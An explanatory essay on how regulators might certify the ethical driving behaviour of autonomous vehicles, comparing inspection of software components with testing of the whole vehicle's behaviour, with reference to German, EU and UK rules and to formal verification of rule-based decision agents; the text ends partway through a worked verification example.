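# Certifying the ethical behaviour of autonomous vehicles: judging the parts or judging the output

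## How driverless vehicles are approved, and what an ethical requirement on one looks like

An autonomous vehicle, which statutes often call "automated" or "self-driving", does all of the driving without human supervision in at least some conditions. The hardware and software that do the driving make up its automated driving system (ADS). The *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a consultation document from the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defines an ADS in much the same way. It adds that a system still counts as an ADS if it works only within a limited operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the developer designed it for. A robotaxi that serves one city and does not run in snow is therefore an autonomous vehicle.

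Before a driverless vehicle carries people on public roads, somebody has to decide that it drives acceptably. Most of that decision is about safety, meaning how often and how badly the vehicle crashes, but part of it is ethical. A vehicle could crash less often than human drivers do and still shift risk onto pedestrians, or crowd cyclists to save its passengers a few seconds. An ethical requirement is a demand on the vehicle's behaviour or design based on moral concerns like these. Certification is a formal decision, by an authority or an independent body, that a vehicle meets stated requirements. Specialists disagree about whether certifiers can judge if a vehicle meets an ethical requirement by examining its parts, or only by assessing what the whole vehicle does.

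### A pedestrian steps out

Suppose a car with an ADS is travelling at 50 km/h along a street with vans parked on one side, and a woman steps out from between two of them, 18 metres ahead. If the ADS is made of separate parts, five things happen in quick succession.

Cameras, radar and usually lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detect the pedestrian, but they return only pixels, echoes and points, none of them yet labelled as a person. Perception software, mostly trained neural networks, turns this raw data into a list of objects, each with a type, a position, a speed and a degree of confidence. She appears on the list as a pedestrian 18 metres ahead, walking across the lane, with 80% confidence. Prediction software then estimates how every object will move over the next few seconds, typically as several possible paths with a probability for each, since she may keep walking,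 freeze or jump back. The planner generates candidate paths and speeds for the car and selects one. Finally, the control software converts that plan into brake pressure and steering angle and corrects both many times a second. *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design. Learning from Autonomous Cars Ethics* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione, 2021) summarises this loop as "sense, decide, act".

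The planner is where a moral choice is easiest to see. A common design gives every candidate path a cost and takes the cheapest. In simplified form:

cost = a × (risk to people outside) + b × (risk to occupants) + c × (delay) + d × (discomfort)

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The weights a to d were either set by an engineer at the developer or produced by training that an engineer set up. Hard braking protects the woman but slightly raises the chance that the car behind will hit the vehicle. If b is far larger than a, the vehicle may brake more gently, putting her in more danger to spare the passengers a small chance of whiplash. Other parts have moral content too, though it is less visible. A pedestrian detector whose training images contained few wheelchair users may detect them later than it detects other people, without anyone intending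 it.

A component, then, is any identifiable part of the ADS: the pedestrian detector, the planner, or the dataset that trained the detector. The output is what the whole vehicle does, which covers its speed, its path, the gaps it leaves, its signals and its collisions. Both yield evidence about the same event. "The detector found her 0.3 seconds after she came into view" describes a component, and "the car stopped a metre short of her" describes an output. A bystander on the pavement could report only the second. Component-level assurance means showing that a vehicle meets a requirement by examining or proving properties of a part, while output-based assurance means showing it from the behaviour of the whole vehicle, in tests or in service. (Some newer systems replace most of the chain with a single trained network, an end-to-end model, and so have fewer parts to examine.)

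### How ordinary cars get approved

Vehicle regulators have long experience of certifying parts. In the EU, Britain and Japan, a new design needs type approval before anyone may sell it. The manufacturer applies, a testing body known as a technical service tests the design, and an approval authority grants or refuses approval. Each EU member state has its own authority and accepts the approvals of the others. An authority can approve a whole vehicle, a system that makes sense only once installed (such as the brakes), or a component that fits any vehicle (such as a lamp or a seat belt). The United Nations regulations behind much of this law are also divided by part. A 2026 list from the Council of the EU has separate entries for door latches and hinges, the steering mechanism and the braking of heavy vehicles.

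In the United States, by contrast, the federal government runs no type approval and issues no permits before sale, according to NHTSA. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover only a relatively small part of the vehicle. This duty comes from the Safety Act, the statute under which NHTSA works (NHTSA, 2020). An ADS changes little, since a later NHTSA notice confirms that manufacturers may already deploy vehicles with one if they comply with existing federal standards and state law. A design that cannot meet every standard needs an exemption, and in 2025 NHTSA announced improvements to how it decides exemption applications. A driverless car with conventional seats, belts and lamps can therefore reach the road without any federal official having judged how it drives, although some states, including California, require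 their own permits. Congress is considering bills on the subject, and in June 2026 the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described the SELF DRIVE Act as the leading one.

The two regimes differ over who decides and when, but for ordinary cars both rely mainly on tests of parts and of narrow functions. This worked well. A brake, for example, has one job. A test track can measure how far a car travels from a given speed before it stops, and the result holds for the next car off the production line. The few conditions that matter are load, temperature and whether the surface is wet or dry. Nobody had to ask whether the brake would come on at the right moment, because that was up to the driver, whom the state tested separately and could prosecute afterwards.

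In *Extending automotive certification processes to handle autonomous vehicles*, a talk given at the University of York, Saigol calls the existing processes highly effective and highly entrenched, but unsuitable for autonomous vehicles because the software is complex and must handle a wide range of conditions, from road layouts to the behaviour of other road users. For ethics, the absence of a driver matters at least as much. Vehicle regulations never covered courtesy to cyclists, patience behind a slow pedestrian or the decision to cross a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry, because these were left to the driver, whose role the automated driving system (ADS) now takes over as part of the product. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum amended roughly 90 of the old rules for parts so that they still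 apply to vehicles with an ADS. The forum also approved new rules for the driving itself. The type-approval version becomes law unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July.

### Five kinds of ethical requirement

Two expert bodies gave these requirements their first official form. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's transport minister in 2016, published 20 rules in June 2017. Its 14 members, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Three years later a European Commission expert group of 14, mostly academics, published 20 recommendations in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), in part to extend the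 German work.

Lists of this kind can be broad. The table that Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues adapted from their earlier work on self-driving cars has about twenty headings, including environmental sustainability, privacy and stakeholders' involvement. Most of these concern the company or society at large. The requirements that concern how a vehicle drives, and what happens when the driving goes wrong, fall into roughly five kinds.

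One kind of ethical requirement bans the software from using certain information, regardless of who is hurt. The German commission's ninth rule strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, when an accident has become unavoidable, and Germany has since passed a similar ban into law. Britain approached the issue through discrimination law. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Automated Vehicles & Discrimination* (2020) describes a workshop held in York in November 2019 for the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles. Twenty participants discussed how far vehicles should detect characteristics protected by the Equality Act 2010 and base decisions on them.

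Another kind of ethical requirement concerns the fair distribution of risk. Bonnefon and colleagues recommend that no category of road user should face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. A model can therefore reduce total injuries and still fail this test. Suppose that human drivers in a city injure 60 car occupants, 20 pedestrians and 20 cyclists over a certain distance, and that a new automated model injures 20, 15 and 25 over the same distance. Total injuries fall from 100 to 60, but the model fails because it injures more cyclists. The group applies the test to each new model or software update, so a developer cannot offset a harmful one with safer vehicles elsewhere in its fleet. The group also does not accept cleaner air or shorter queues as compensation for added physical harm.

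Special care for those most at risk asks for more than leaving nobody worse off. The German commission wants vehicles to drive defensively and to minimise the risk to vulnerable road users. The European group proposes identifying these users by comparing a group's share of the harm with its share of the time people spend on the road. If cyclists accounted for 5% of that time and 15% of deaths (invented figures again), their share of deaths would be three times their share of time. An authority could then require manufacturers to show how their vehicles bring that ratio down, for instance by slowing near cyclists and leaving them more room, even if that leaves less room for other cars. Bonnefon and colleagues attach three conditions: the vehicle must be able to detect the group reliably, there must be evidence that the group's ratio is high, and the total harm to any other group must not rise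 above its present level.

This is in tension with the ban on information. The European group suggests that a vehicle might take extra care around people such as young children, wheelchair users and visually impaired people, which it can do only if its software recognises them. The German rule forbids distinctions based on age or physical constitution. The two texts do not strictly contradict each other, because the German rule covers unavoidable accidents and the European proposal covers normal driving. But an inspector who found a label for "child" in the perception software would learn very little from it, because compliance would depend on what the planner did with the label, and in which situations.

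The European group sees traffic rules as a means to safety and thinks strict compliance can sometimes defeat that purpose. For example, a car may need to mount the kerb to let an emergency vehicle through. Where a rule and safety conflict, the group sees three options: the authorities can change the rule, the vehicle can hand the decision to a human, or the vehicle can break the rule so long as it can explain why, leaving the courts to decide whether the breach was justified. Comfort and efficiency never justify a breach. The group has doubts about the third option and asks researchers to study how far one can reasonably expect a machine to weigh one norm against another.

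After a crash, or a failure that might lead to one, some requirements apply to the vehicle and others to people. The German commission requires a vehicle in an emergency to bring itself into a "safe condition" without human help. The European group also requires those responsible for the vehicle to be able to account for what happened and for their own part in it. This requirement affects the vehicle's design, because a company can explain a crash only if the vehicle recorded enough about it.

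Neither the German commission nor Bonnefon and colleagues set out to write a test procedure, and their demands cover both how a vehicle is programmed and what results it produces. Under the German rules, systems "must be programmed" to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to a person. The commission also makes licensing conditional on a result, "a positive balance of risks", meaning less harm than human driving causes. Bonnefon and colleagues ask for both within one recommendation, which calls for injury and fatality rates and also for safety figures on each function, such as how well a vehicle recognises traffic lights. The German commission requires official licensing and monitoring of driving systems but does not specify what the licensing official should inspect.

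### Speed and distance come before dilemmas

Public debate about the ethics of driverless cars has long centred on forced choices between lives. The German commission discusses one in which a car on a hillside road meets several children at play and can either drive on towards them or go over the cliff with its occupant. It concluded that nobody can standardise such decisions, or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. It put more weight on designing vehicles so that critical situations do not arise.

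The example of the woman between the vans shows why that emphasis is sensible. Assume that the ADS takes half a second to respond and that the brakes then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. She is 18 metres away. From 50 km/h the car needs about 21 metres to stop, so it hits her at about 22 km/h. From 40 km/h it needs a little over 14 metres and stops more than three metres short of her. Whether she is hurt depends on how fast the car was passing the vans before she appeared, when there was nobody in sight to choose between. A lower speed adds a few seconds to the passengers' journey on every street like this one. The planner's settings already include an ethical judgement about how much delay to accept for her safety.

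Passing distance also affects who bears the risk. A car overtaking a cyclist while a lorry approaches can keep left, keep right or wait. Moving half a metre further from the cyclist lowers the cyclist's risk but transfers some of it to the car's occupants. Waiting lowers the risk to everybody but takes longer.

Such choices must be far more common than forced choices between lives, although Bonnefon and colleagues give no figures for either. A forced choice arises only in the unlikely event that the car can no longer avoid a collision, there are at least two possible victims, the car has enough control left to determine which of them it hits, and its sensors can tell the options apart. An ADS sets the car's speed and position continuously on every trip. In an hour of city traffic, a car may pass hundreds of parked vehicles and a dozen cyclists without facing a forced choice.

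The European group accordingly treats dilemmas as "a limit case of risk management", and remarks that it may be hard to pinpoint when ordinary risk management turns into a dilemma. Under its standard, what a vehicle does in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the vehicle kept to the group's principles throughout the sequence that led to the crash, and if no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. That seems right as far as it goes, and it makes the assessor's task more ordinary than the hillside example suggests, because most of what needs judging is how the vehicle habitually drives. But the standard depends heavily on the word "reasonable", and someone still has to decide, for example, what speed is reasonable for passing a row of vans.

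### The York workshop and the ethical kitemark

On 22 January 2021 the University of York held a workshop where 19 engineers, ethicists and policy specialists discussed an "ethical kitemark" for autonomous vehicles. The original Kitemark belongs to the British standards body BSI, which lets manufacturers put it on products such as motorcycle helmets once BSI has checked them against a published standard. An ethical version would show buyers, passengers and other road users that someone competent had similarly checked the vehicle's conduct.

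An assessor could check the software, the car's behaviour or the developer's decisions. In the case of the woman and the vans, the assessor could examine the weight the planner gives to people outside the car, or test the pedestrian detector on thousands of images of people emerging from behind obstacles. The assessor could instead ignore the software, drive the car repeatedly past parked vans while dummies step out, and record its speed and where it stops. Or the assessor could ask the developer who chose the weights, on what grounds, and who had the authority to object.

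The participants found that the idea of a kitemark confused assurance of the system with assurance of the process. A mark on a car might mean that the car drives ethically or that its maker developed it ethically, but a conscientious company can still ship a car that passes cyclists too closely. This distinction doesn't settle whether assurance of the system should examine its components or its output. The participants still agreed that some kind of certification was coming and would be a good thing.

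## The case for judging only how the vehicle behaves

At the York workshop, Jamie Hodsdon of the British government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles argued that no input except training data seemed open to ethical certification, and that "you could only judge the output behaviour". The exception makes sense because an assessor can count the wheelchair users in a set of training images and object that there are too few. But it is hard to know what the same assessor could say about a planner that gives delay a weight of 4 when a rival's planner gives it 3.

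Neither number is considerate or inconsiderate by itself, because its effect depends on the rest of the system. Suppose one pedestrian detector finds people 0.3 seconds later than another. During that delay, a car covers 2.5 metres at 30 km/h and about 4.2 metres at 50 km/h. A developer can tolerate the slower detector if its cars creep past parked vans, but probably not if they pass them at full speed. Giving heavy weight to harm to people outside the vehicle doesn't protect a cyclist if the prediction software wrongly predicts that the cyclist will turn off. The vehicle's conduct comes from all the parts working together on a particular road, and on Hodsdon's view an assessor should look for it there.

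The law already treats human drivers in much this way. In British law, driving is careless if it falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, and a court decides this mainly from what the car did. A motorist who passes 30 centimetres from a cyclist commits the offence regardless of their attitude towards cyclists.

Rules about behaviour also last longer than rules about parts. A requirement to leave cyclists 1.5 metres of room applies equally to a planner that engineers wrote by hand and to an end-to-end model, whereas a requirement on the planner's cost function no longer applies once a developer stops using a cost function. The assessor needs no access to source code, so manufacturers can keep their trade secrets. Outsiders can also check behaviour themselves. A cycling charity could measure how much room a company's robotaxis leave with a camera and a tape measure,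 but it could not inspect the planner's weights.

Car makers are also used to approval by results. In an article for the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, Monkhouse (2025) describes automotive safety testing as historically "performance-led", meaning that a vehicle is approved if it demonstrates the required capabilities in the test. Aerospace authorities look much harder at the engineering procedures behind the result. This history helps explain why judging only behaviour appeals to vehicle regulators, but it is weak support for that position because those tests never covered the driving itself.

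### Trade-offs that show only across a fleet

One argument for judging output is that some moral choices can't be seen in any single journey. In the trolley problem, a thought experiment, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Jean-François Bonnefon, a member of the European Commission's expert group, has described a statistical version with Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan. They argue that small adjustments to how a driverless car drives shift small amounts of risk from one kind of road user to another, and that over enough kilometres those adjustments determine who gets hurt.

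Suppose a developer can set the gap a car leaves when it overtakes a cyclist while a lorry approaches at either 1.5 metres or 1 metre, and that its fleet makes 100 million such passes a year. With the wider gap, the fleet injures 5 cyclists and 6 car occupants. With the narrower one, it injures 10 cyclists and 2 occupants. (All the numbers are invented.) The totals, 11 and 12, are almost the same, but the settings differ a great deal in who bears the harm. The car never chooses between two people under either setting. The injury counts would show the difference directly, whereas an engineer who read the planner's code would find only a distance in metres and could not work out from it how many people of each kind the fleet would injure.

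Regulators can already see data of roughly this kind. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation paper, cites research by the American robotaxi company Waymo covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists. On these figures all three groups are safer, as Bonnefon and colleagues' recommendation on fair distribution requires, and measuring this did not require inspecting the software. But the categories are broad, so a 92% fall for all pedestrians is compatible with a much smaller fall, or even a rise, for those in wheelchairs.

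Injury counts are hard to use for certification because they exist only once a fleet is on the road and has injured people, and the fleet may have to drive a very long way before the counts are reliable. An authority that has to decide beforehand needs something it can observe in a few weeks, such as the gap the vehicle leaves or its speed past parked vans. These are still outputs, but to know that a 1-metre gap is too small, the authority must already have some idea of how the size of the gap affects injuries.

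### Britain's ten draft principles

The British government is trying to define good driving behaviour for automated vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport decides whether a vehicle can travel "safely and legally" without a human monitoring it, and must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles when doing so. The government published a draft of the statement on 17 June 2026. Most of its ten principles are things a driving instructor might teach. Vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and the weather, behave predictably, and respond safely to the emergency services.

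The choice of behaviours was deliberate. In 2025 the government asked for views on what "careful and competent" driving means. No clear definition emerged, but most respondents listed things that good drivers do. Members of the public did the same at six workshops that the Department for Transport commissioned. They found it easier to describe driving than to talk about statistics or outcomes, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving exam as the benchmark. Behaviours are also practical for the government, because officials can test them before authorising a vehicle and use the same list after a collision to judge whether the vehicle drove acceptably and whether to impose a sanction.

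The government then infers that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. This is a reasonable working assumption, but it could be wrong. Officials will see each vehicle in only a sample of situations, and a vehicle can drive well in all of them and still have a rare fault that no human driver has, such as failing to recognise a person carrying a large mirror.

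Most of the ethical content is in two of the principles. Under Principle 7, vehicles should interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision, which includes being considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people. An observer outside the vehicle can measure this consideration by whether the vehicle slows down, leaves more room or waits. The observer does not need to know whether the software has a label for "older adult" or simply drives gently around anyone who walks slowly.

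Principle 6 is in the same list, but an examiner in the passenger seat could not check it. It requires self-driving vehicles to improve road safety in Great Britain "for all", which includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". Whether they do so is a fact about a fleet, the kind Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had in mind. The Act provides a suitable check by requiring the Secretary of State to assess the performance of authorised vehicles every year, including how far it is consistent with the principles. Before authorisation, officials can only predict whether a vehicle will satisfy principle 6.

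The word "disproportionate" also leaves room for argument, because the draft does not define it. The new model in the earlier city example, which injures a quarter more cyclists, fails the European group's test outright, but it fails principle 6 only if that rise counts as disproportionate. Elsewhere in the consultation paper, the government says it believes that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. That is a stricter standard, and it would have been better to put it in the draft principle.

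The draft, too, covers more than behaviour. Under Principle 10, designers must take account of the territory where the vehicle will operate, and any data from human drivers used to judge safety should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This second condition concerns the evidence used to judge behaviour. It matters ethically because a vehicle can look careful if the people it is compared with drive badly enough.

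The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, the deadline in the government's press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The government does not appear to have published its response yet, so the ten principles remain a draft. ITS UK, an industry association with more than 200 members in transport technology, supports the draft as a foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements to go with it.

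There is also a technical reason for wanting metrics, besides the certainty that an industry body might be expected to ask for. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, worked on a prototype database of traffic scenarios for use in type approval. They point out that people cannot practically review the results by hand at the scale required, so software has to do most of the marking. Their framework deals with safety in normal driving. Ethical requirements are harder to mark, because a program can check whether a vehicle "left at least 1.5 metres" but not whether it "was considerate". Somebody has to turn "considerate" into measurable criteria for every common situation, and choosing the figures involves much of the moral judgement.

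### Examining the vehicle like a learner driver

One way to avoid choosing every figure in advance is to use the judgement of driving examiners. According to *Automated vehicles*, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs Britain's driving tests, and the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), a British type-approval authority, have worked together on a set of behavioural competencies for autonomous vehicles, based on the framework that driving examiners use. Officials will first use it for companies that want to run commercial pilots and need a special order, a permit for vehicles outside the normal rules. The government expects it to support full authorisation later.

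The Dutch approval authority, RDW, is considering something similar for automated lane keeping systems, which steer and brake within a lane. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to be admitted to the examiner training programme at the CBR, which runs Dutch driving tests. This is a clever choice because it requires much better driving than the average motorist's without requiring perfection, and it uses a selection standard that already exists. RDW's assessors would compare the vehicle's driving with that of such a driver under several headings drawn from human driving standards.

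The analogy with the driving test is attractive because society already trusts a test of behaviour. A seventeen-year-old may drive a car past a school after an examiner has watched them drive for about forty minutes, and nobody thinks the licence is worthless because the examiner didn't inspect their thoughts.

But a driving test can be that short only because the examiner assumes so much about the candidate. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) calls a software system reliable to the extent that it makes good decisions in all situations, including the rare ones where it should override a rule. A forty-minute test cannot establish that for anybody. It covers a few junctions, a roundabout, some parked cars and perhaps one cyclist. The examiner does not check whether the candidate would recognise a child in a dinosaur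 costume as a child, expect somebody to run after a ball, or slow down for a crowd outside a stadium, because nearly every seventeen-year-old can do these things. The examiner can also assume that the candidate has good reason to fear a crash and will be much the same person the following week.

None of this holds for an ADS. It may handle a difficult roundabout better than the examiner could and then fail to detect a pedestrian whose coat matches the wall behind them. Success at a hard task is much weaker evidence of competence at easier ones in a machine than in a human, because human abilities occur together in familiar combinations. A software update can also change overnight how the whole fleet drives.

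Defenders of output testing can reasonably reply that the test could be much longer than a forty-minute human driving test. An ADS doesn't get tired, and a developer can run it through a million simulated junctions. A human licence covers one person, whereas every car with the same hardware and software drives in essentially the same way, so an authority can justify spending months on a test whose result applies to thousands of vehicles.

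This answers the complaint about length, but it doesn't fully answer the one about assumptions. However long the test is, somebody has to decide which situations to include, and a human candidate's assumed abilities cover the ones that everyone forgot. Even the ordinary British driving test checks a component, eyesight, as well as output. Before the drive, the examiner asks the candidate to read a number plate from 20 metres away and fails anyone who can't. The examiner could instead wait to see whether poor eyesight leads to poor driving, but testing the eyes is quicker, safer and more informative about future journeys.

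### Scenario tests in the European Union

The EU has already put a longer test into law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval of the ADS in fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, or that park themselves. Its assessment relies heavily on scenarios, meaning sequences or combinations of situations in which the ADS must drive acceptably. Nominal scenarios are everyday ones, such as a car ahead slowing down. Critical scenarios involve rare or demanding conditions, such as low sun that dazzles the cameras. In failure scenarios, part of the vehicle breaks.

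The regulation gives a minimum set of scenarios, and the manufacturer has to add its own. It lists the objects that the vehicle may meet within its ODD, works out what each might do, and pairs each event with a suitable response. In the regulation's example of such a list, the response to a cyclist riding in the vehicle's lane is to yield and follow. The response to a pedestrian crossing the road is to yield, decelerate and stop, whether or not the pedestrian is using a crossing. So even a simple list of responses includes an ethical decision, in this case to give people who cross in the wrong place the same care as everyone else.

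Some responses come with figures. The vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h, at any vehicle speed up to 60 km/h. For a road user who moves into the vehicle's lane, the duty depends on the time to collision, which is how long it would take the two to meet if neither changed speed. For an ordinary vehicle with belted passengers, the regulation's assumptions give this threshold in seconds:

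minimum time to collision = v / (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.15

Here v is the speed in metres per second at which the vehicle is closing on the road user, and 6 is the assumed braking in metres per second squared. Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v² / (2 × 6), and dividing by v turns this distance into a time to collision. The threshold also includes 0.1 seconds for the ADS to start braking and 0.15 seconds for the brakes to build up, which is half the 0.3 seconds they take to reach full force. At 50 km/h the threshold is 1.41 seconds. If the time to collision is longer than this when the road user moves in, the vehicle must avoid the collision. If it is shorter, the manufacturer may in some cases aim to reduce the harm instead.

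Surprisingly, the car that hit the woman who stepped out between the vans meets these rules. She was 18 metres from the car, which was travelling at 50 km/h, so the time to collision was 1.3 seconds. That is below the threshold, which also applies only to people who were visible for at least 0.72 seconds before they moved into the lane, and the vans hid her. For a hidden pedestrian, the regulation requires the vehicle to cut its speed by at least 20 km/h before impact. The car slowed by 28 km/h, well above the minimum, and hit her at about 22 km/h. The car that drove past the vans at 40 km/h and never touched her gets the same pass on this criterion.

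The regulation does address the earlier choice of speed, but without setting a figure. The ADS must show "anticipatory behaviour" and minimise risk when a critical situation could become imminent, and the text specifically mentions vulnerable road users who are hidden from view. An authority could refuse approval on that ground, but it would have to decide for itself what speed past a row of vans is anticipatory enough, and a manufacturer could point out that its car had met every numerical requirement. The numerical requirements therefore cover the emergency, while the authority has to judge the driving habits that led to it, which matter more ethically. Regulators could set a figure for those habits and still judge only output, because speed past parked vans is as easy to measure as speed at impact.

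The approval authority or its technical service must carry out or witness a minimum set of tests, and simulation alone is not enough for approval. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature. On the track, dummies cross the lane, swerve within it or walk along it, and the vehicle turns right across the path of a cyclist travelling at 15 km/h. In another test, the vehicle must not brake violently for something harmless, such as a manhole lid. On public roads, the testers watch how it deals with roundabouts, roadworks and signals from police officers. They must also confirm, much as a driving examiner would, that it shows "reasonable cooperative and anticipatory behaviour" near vulnerable road users and when merging in dense traffic.

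An amendment in March 2026 extended this approach to parking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes it possible to approve self-parking cars in unlimited numbers, where each type had been limited to 1,500 registrations a year. At no more than 30 km/h, such a car must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, so the allowances for late or hidden pedestrians no longer apply. Testers put the "smallest relevant object" in places such as behind a curve or at the top and bottom of a ramp, and check that the car stops.

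That object, which the manufacturer specifies, stands for the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The test reliably shows that the car stops for whatever the manufacturer said it would stop for. Whether it would also stop for a crawling toddler depends on which object the manufacturer chooses and whether the authority questions that choice. The main regulation does call for special attention to children and prams in car parks, but a purely behavioural test is only as demanding as its scenario, and the manufacturer writes an important part of this one.

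### What the approval authority still asks to see

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, a legal and social analysis of the 2022 regulation, treats scenario testing as one of three changes in how Europe regulates vehicles. The tests evaluate the system's overall behaviour rather than the mechanisms of specific components. The other changes are that the ODD limits where an ADS may drive, and that on-road testing and monitoring after sale have made testing a vehicle less distinct from deploying it. Eriksson starts from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's account of why algorithms are opaque, which covers secrecy, lack of technical knowledge and the complexity of machine learning. Eriksson adds that opacity also arises because some behaviour emerges only when a machine interacts with an open physical environment.

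This addition supports Hodsdon. If part of a vehicle's conduct emerges only on the street, access to the software cannot reveal it beforehand. But Eriksson concludes from the same fact that the public become subjects in a real-world experiment, because the regulation leaves the uncertainty unresolved at approval and relies on continuing to adjust both the rules and the technology afterwards. This is a serious problem for an ethical requirement, since the cyclists who supply the evidence on whether a fleet treats cyclists fairly have not agreed to take part. Learner drivers also practise on public roads, but they do so one at a time and with an instructor beside them.

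Even in this regime, the approval authority considers more than behaviour. The manufacturer's application must include an information document that gives an overview of the major components, including control units, sensors, actuators and maps. The document must also outline the software architecture and explain how the manufacturer chose the implementation of the system's logic. The March 2026 amendment left these requirements in place. A fuller set of documents must list every variable the ADS senses and describe how each affects its behaviour. More sensitive analysis can stay on the manufacturer's premises, where the authority may inspect it, which weakens trade secrecy as a reason for not examining the software.

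The authority uses much of this paperwork to find points that look doubtful, then orders tests to check them. It must also simulate faults in individual units and see how the vehicle reacts, which uses knowledge of the parts to learn about the whole. Someone who thinks only behaviour counts could accept all of this by treating the documents as a guide to what to test and still basing the result on how the vehicle behaves.

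One requirement in the regulation is harder to check from behaviour alone. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the ADS must not weight people differently on the basis of personal characteristics. A tester could simulate thousands of unavoidable collisions, swapping an adult for a child or a young woman for an old man, and look for any change in what the vehicle does. A change would be good evidence of a breach, but the absence of one would cover only the characteristics and situations that the tester had thought to include. Reading the documents that describe how each sensed variable affects the vehicle's behaviour is a more direct check, at least where the decision is made in a part that somebody can read.

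## The case for putting ethical decisions in a part that can be verified

Hodsdon takes the vehicle's design as given. At the same York workshop, the computer scientist Michael Fisher argued for changing the design so that an assessor can check more than the vehicle's behaviour. A rule-based component would make the high-level decisions, such as whether to overtake, wait or pull over. The learned parts would do narrower jobs, such as spotting a cyclist in a camera image. An assessor could then verify the rule-based component by proving mathematically that its decisions always meet stated requirements. Fisher would disallow learned decision-makers in critical areas where nobody can give strong evidence about them.

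Simon Burton, a specialist in the safety of automated driving, objected that this would rule out techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Fisher kept the restriction only where decisions are critical and the evidence is weak. Burton's objection still matters because a learned planner might drive better than a rule-based one, and banning it would then allow injuries it could have prevented. How much Fisher's condition rules out depends on what counts as strong evidence. A regulator who accepts tens of millions of miles with few injuries could apply the condition and still approve a learned planner, perhaps with a rule-based monitor checking its decisions.

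The same division appears in robotics for dangerous places. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, describe a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. A rule-based program chooses where it goes next, and machine learning handles only functions such as classifying images. Staff of Britain's nuclear regulator had co-written an earlier set of principles under which autonomous components should be "as transparent and verifiable as possible", so at least one safety authority has shown interest in the approach.

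### From a list of options to a proof

The method starts with a separate program, the agent, which chooses among options that other software proposes. The agent usually stores beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a statement that the program currently treats as true, such as "the oncoming lane is clear". *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that also has an ethical policy, a list, ranked by importance, of principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". Other software marks which principles each option would violate. The agent then picks the least unethical option according to the list.

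Next, an engineer writes the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". For example, the requirement might be that the agent never chooses an option it believes to be unethical when it has an ethical one. A program called a model checker then examines every state the agent can reach from its starting state, under every input the engineer's model allows. If the requirement holds in all of them, the checker has proved it. If it fails in any, the checker returns a counterexample, a step-by-step record of how the agent reached the violation. An engineer can use that record to find the faulty rule.

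Ordinary model checkers examine a simplified description of a program, and the description may be wrong. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) avoids this problem by checking the code that the agent will run. Fisher and colleagues note, however, that checking real code can be slow and complex. A model checker may be unable to verify a large program at all, which is one reason for keeping the agent small and separate from everything else.

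### Passing a cyclist on a road with a solid line

Suppose a car is behind a cyclist on a two-way road with a solid white line down the middle. The agent has three options. It can wait behind the cyclist, squeeze past inside the lane with 0.8 metres to spare, or cross the line and leave 1.5 metres. In Britain, a driver may cross a solid line to pass a cyclist who is doing 10 mph or less, if the road is clear. The developer gives the agent four rules, the most important first:

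1. Do not enter the oncoming lane unless it is clear.
2. Do not pass a cyclist with less than 1.5 metres of room.
3. Do not cross a solid line, except to pass a cyclist doing 10 mph or less.
4. Do not hold up the traffic behind.

The agent applies the rules in order, discarding the options that break each rule unless all the remaining options do. If the oncoming lane is clear and the cyclist is slow, rule 2 removes squeezing past and rule 4 removes waiting, so the car crosses the line. If a lorry is coming, rule 1 removes crossing and rule 2 removes squeezing past, so the car waits, even though waiting breaks rule 4.

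A certifier might want a proof of this property:

always (the agent chooses to squeeze past → it believes that every other option risks a head-on collision)

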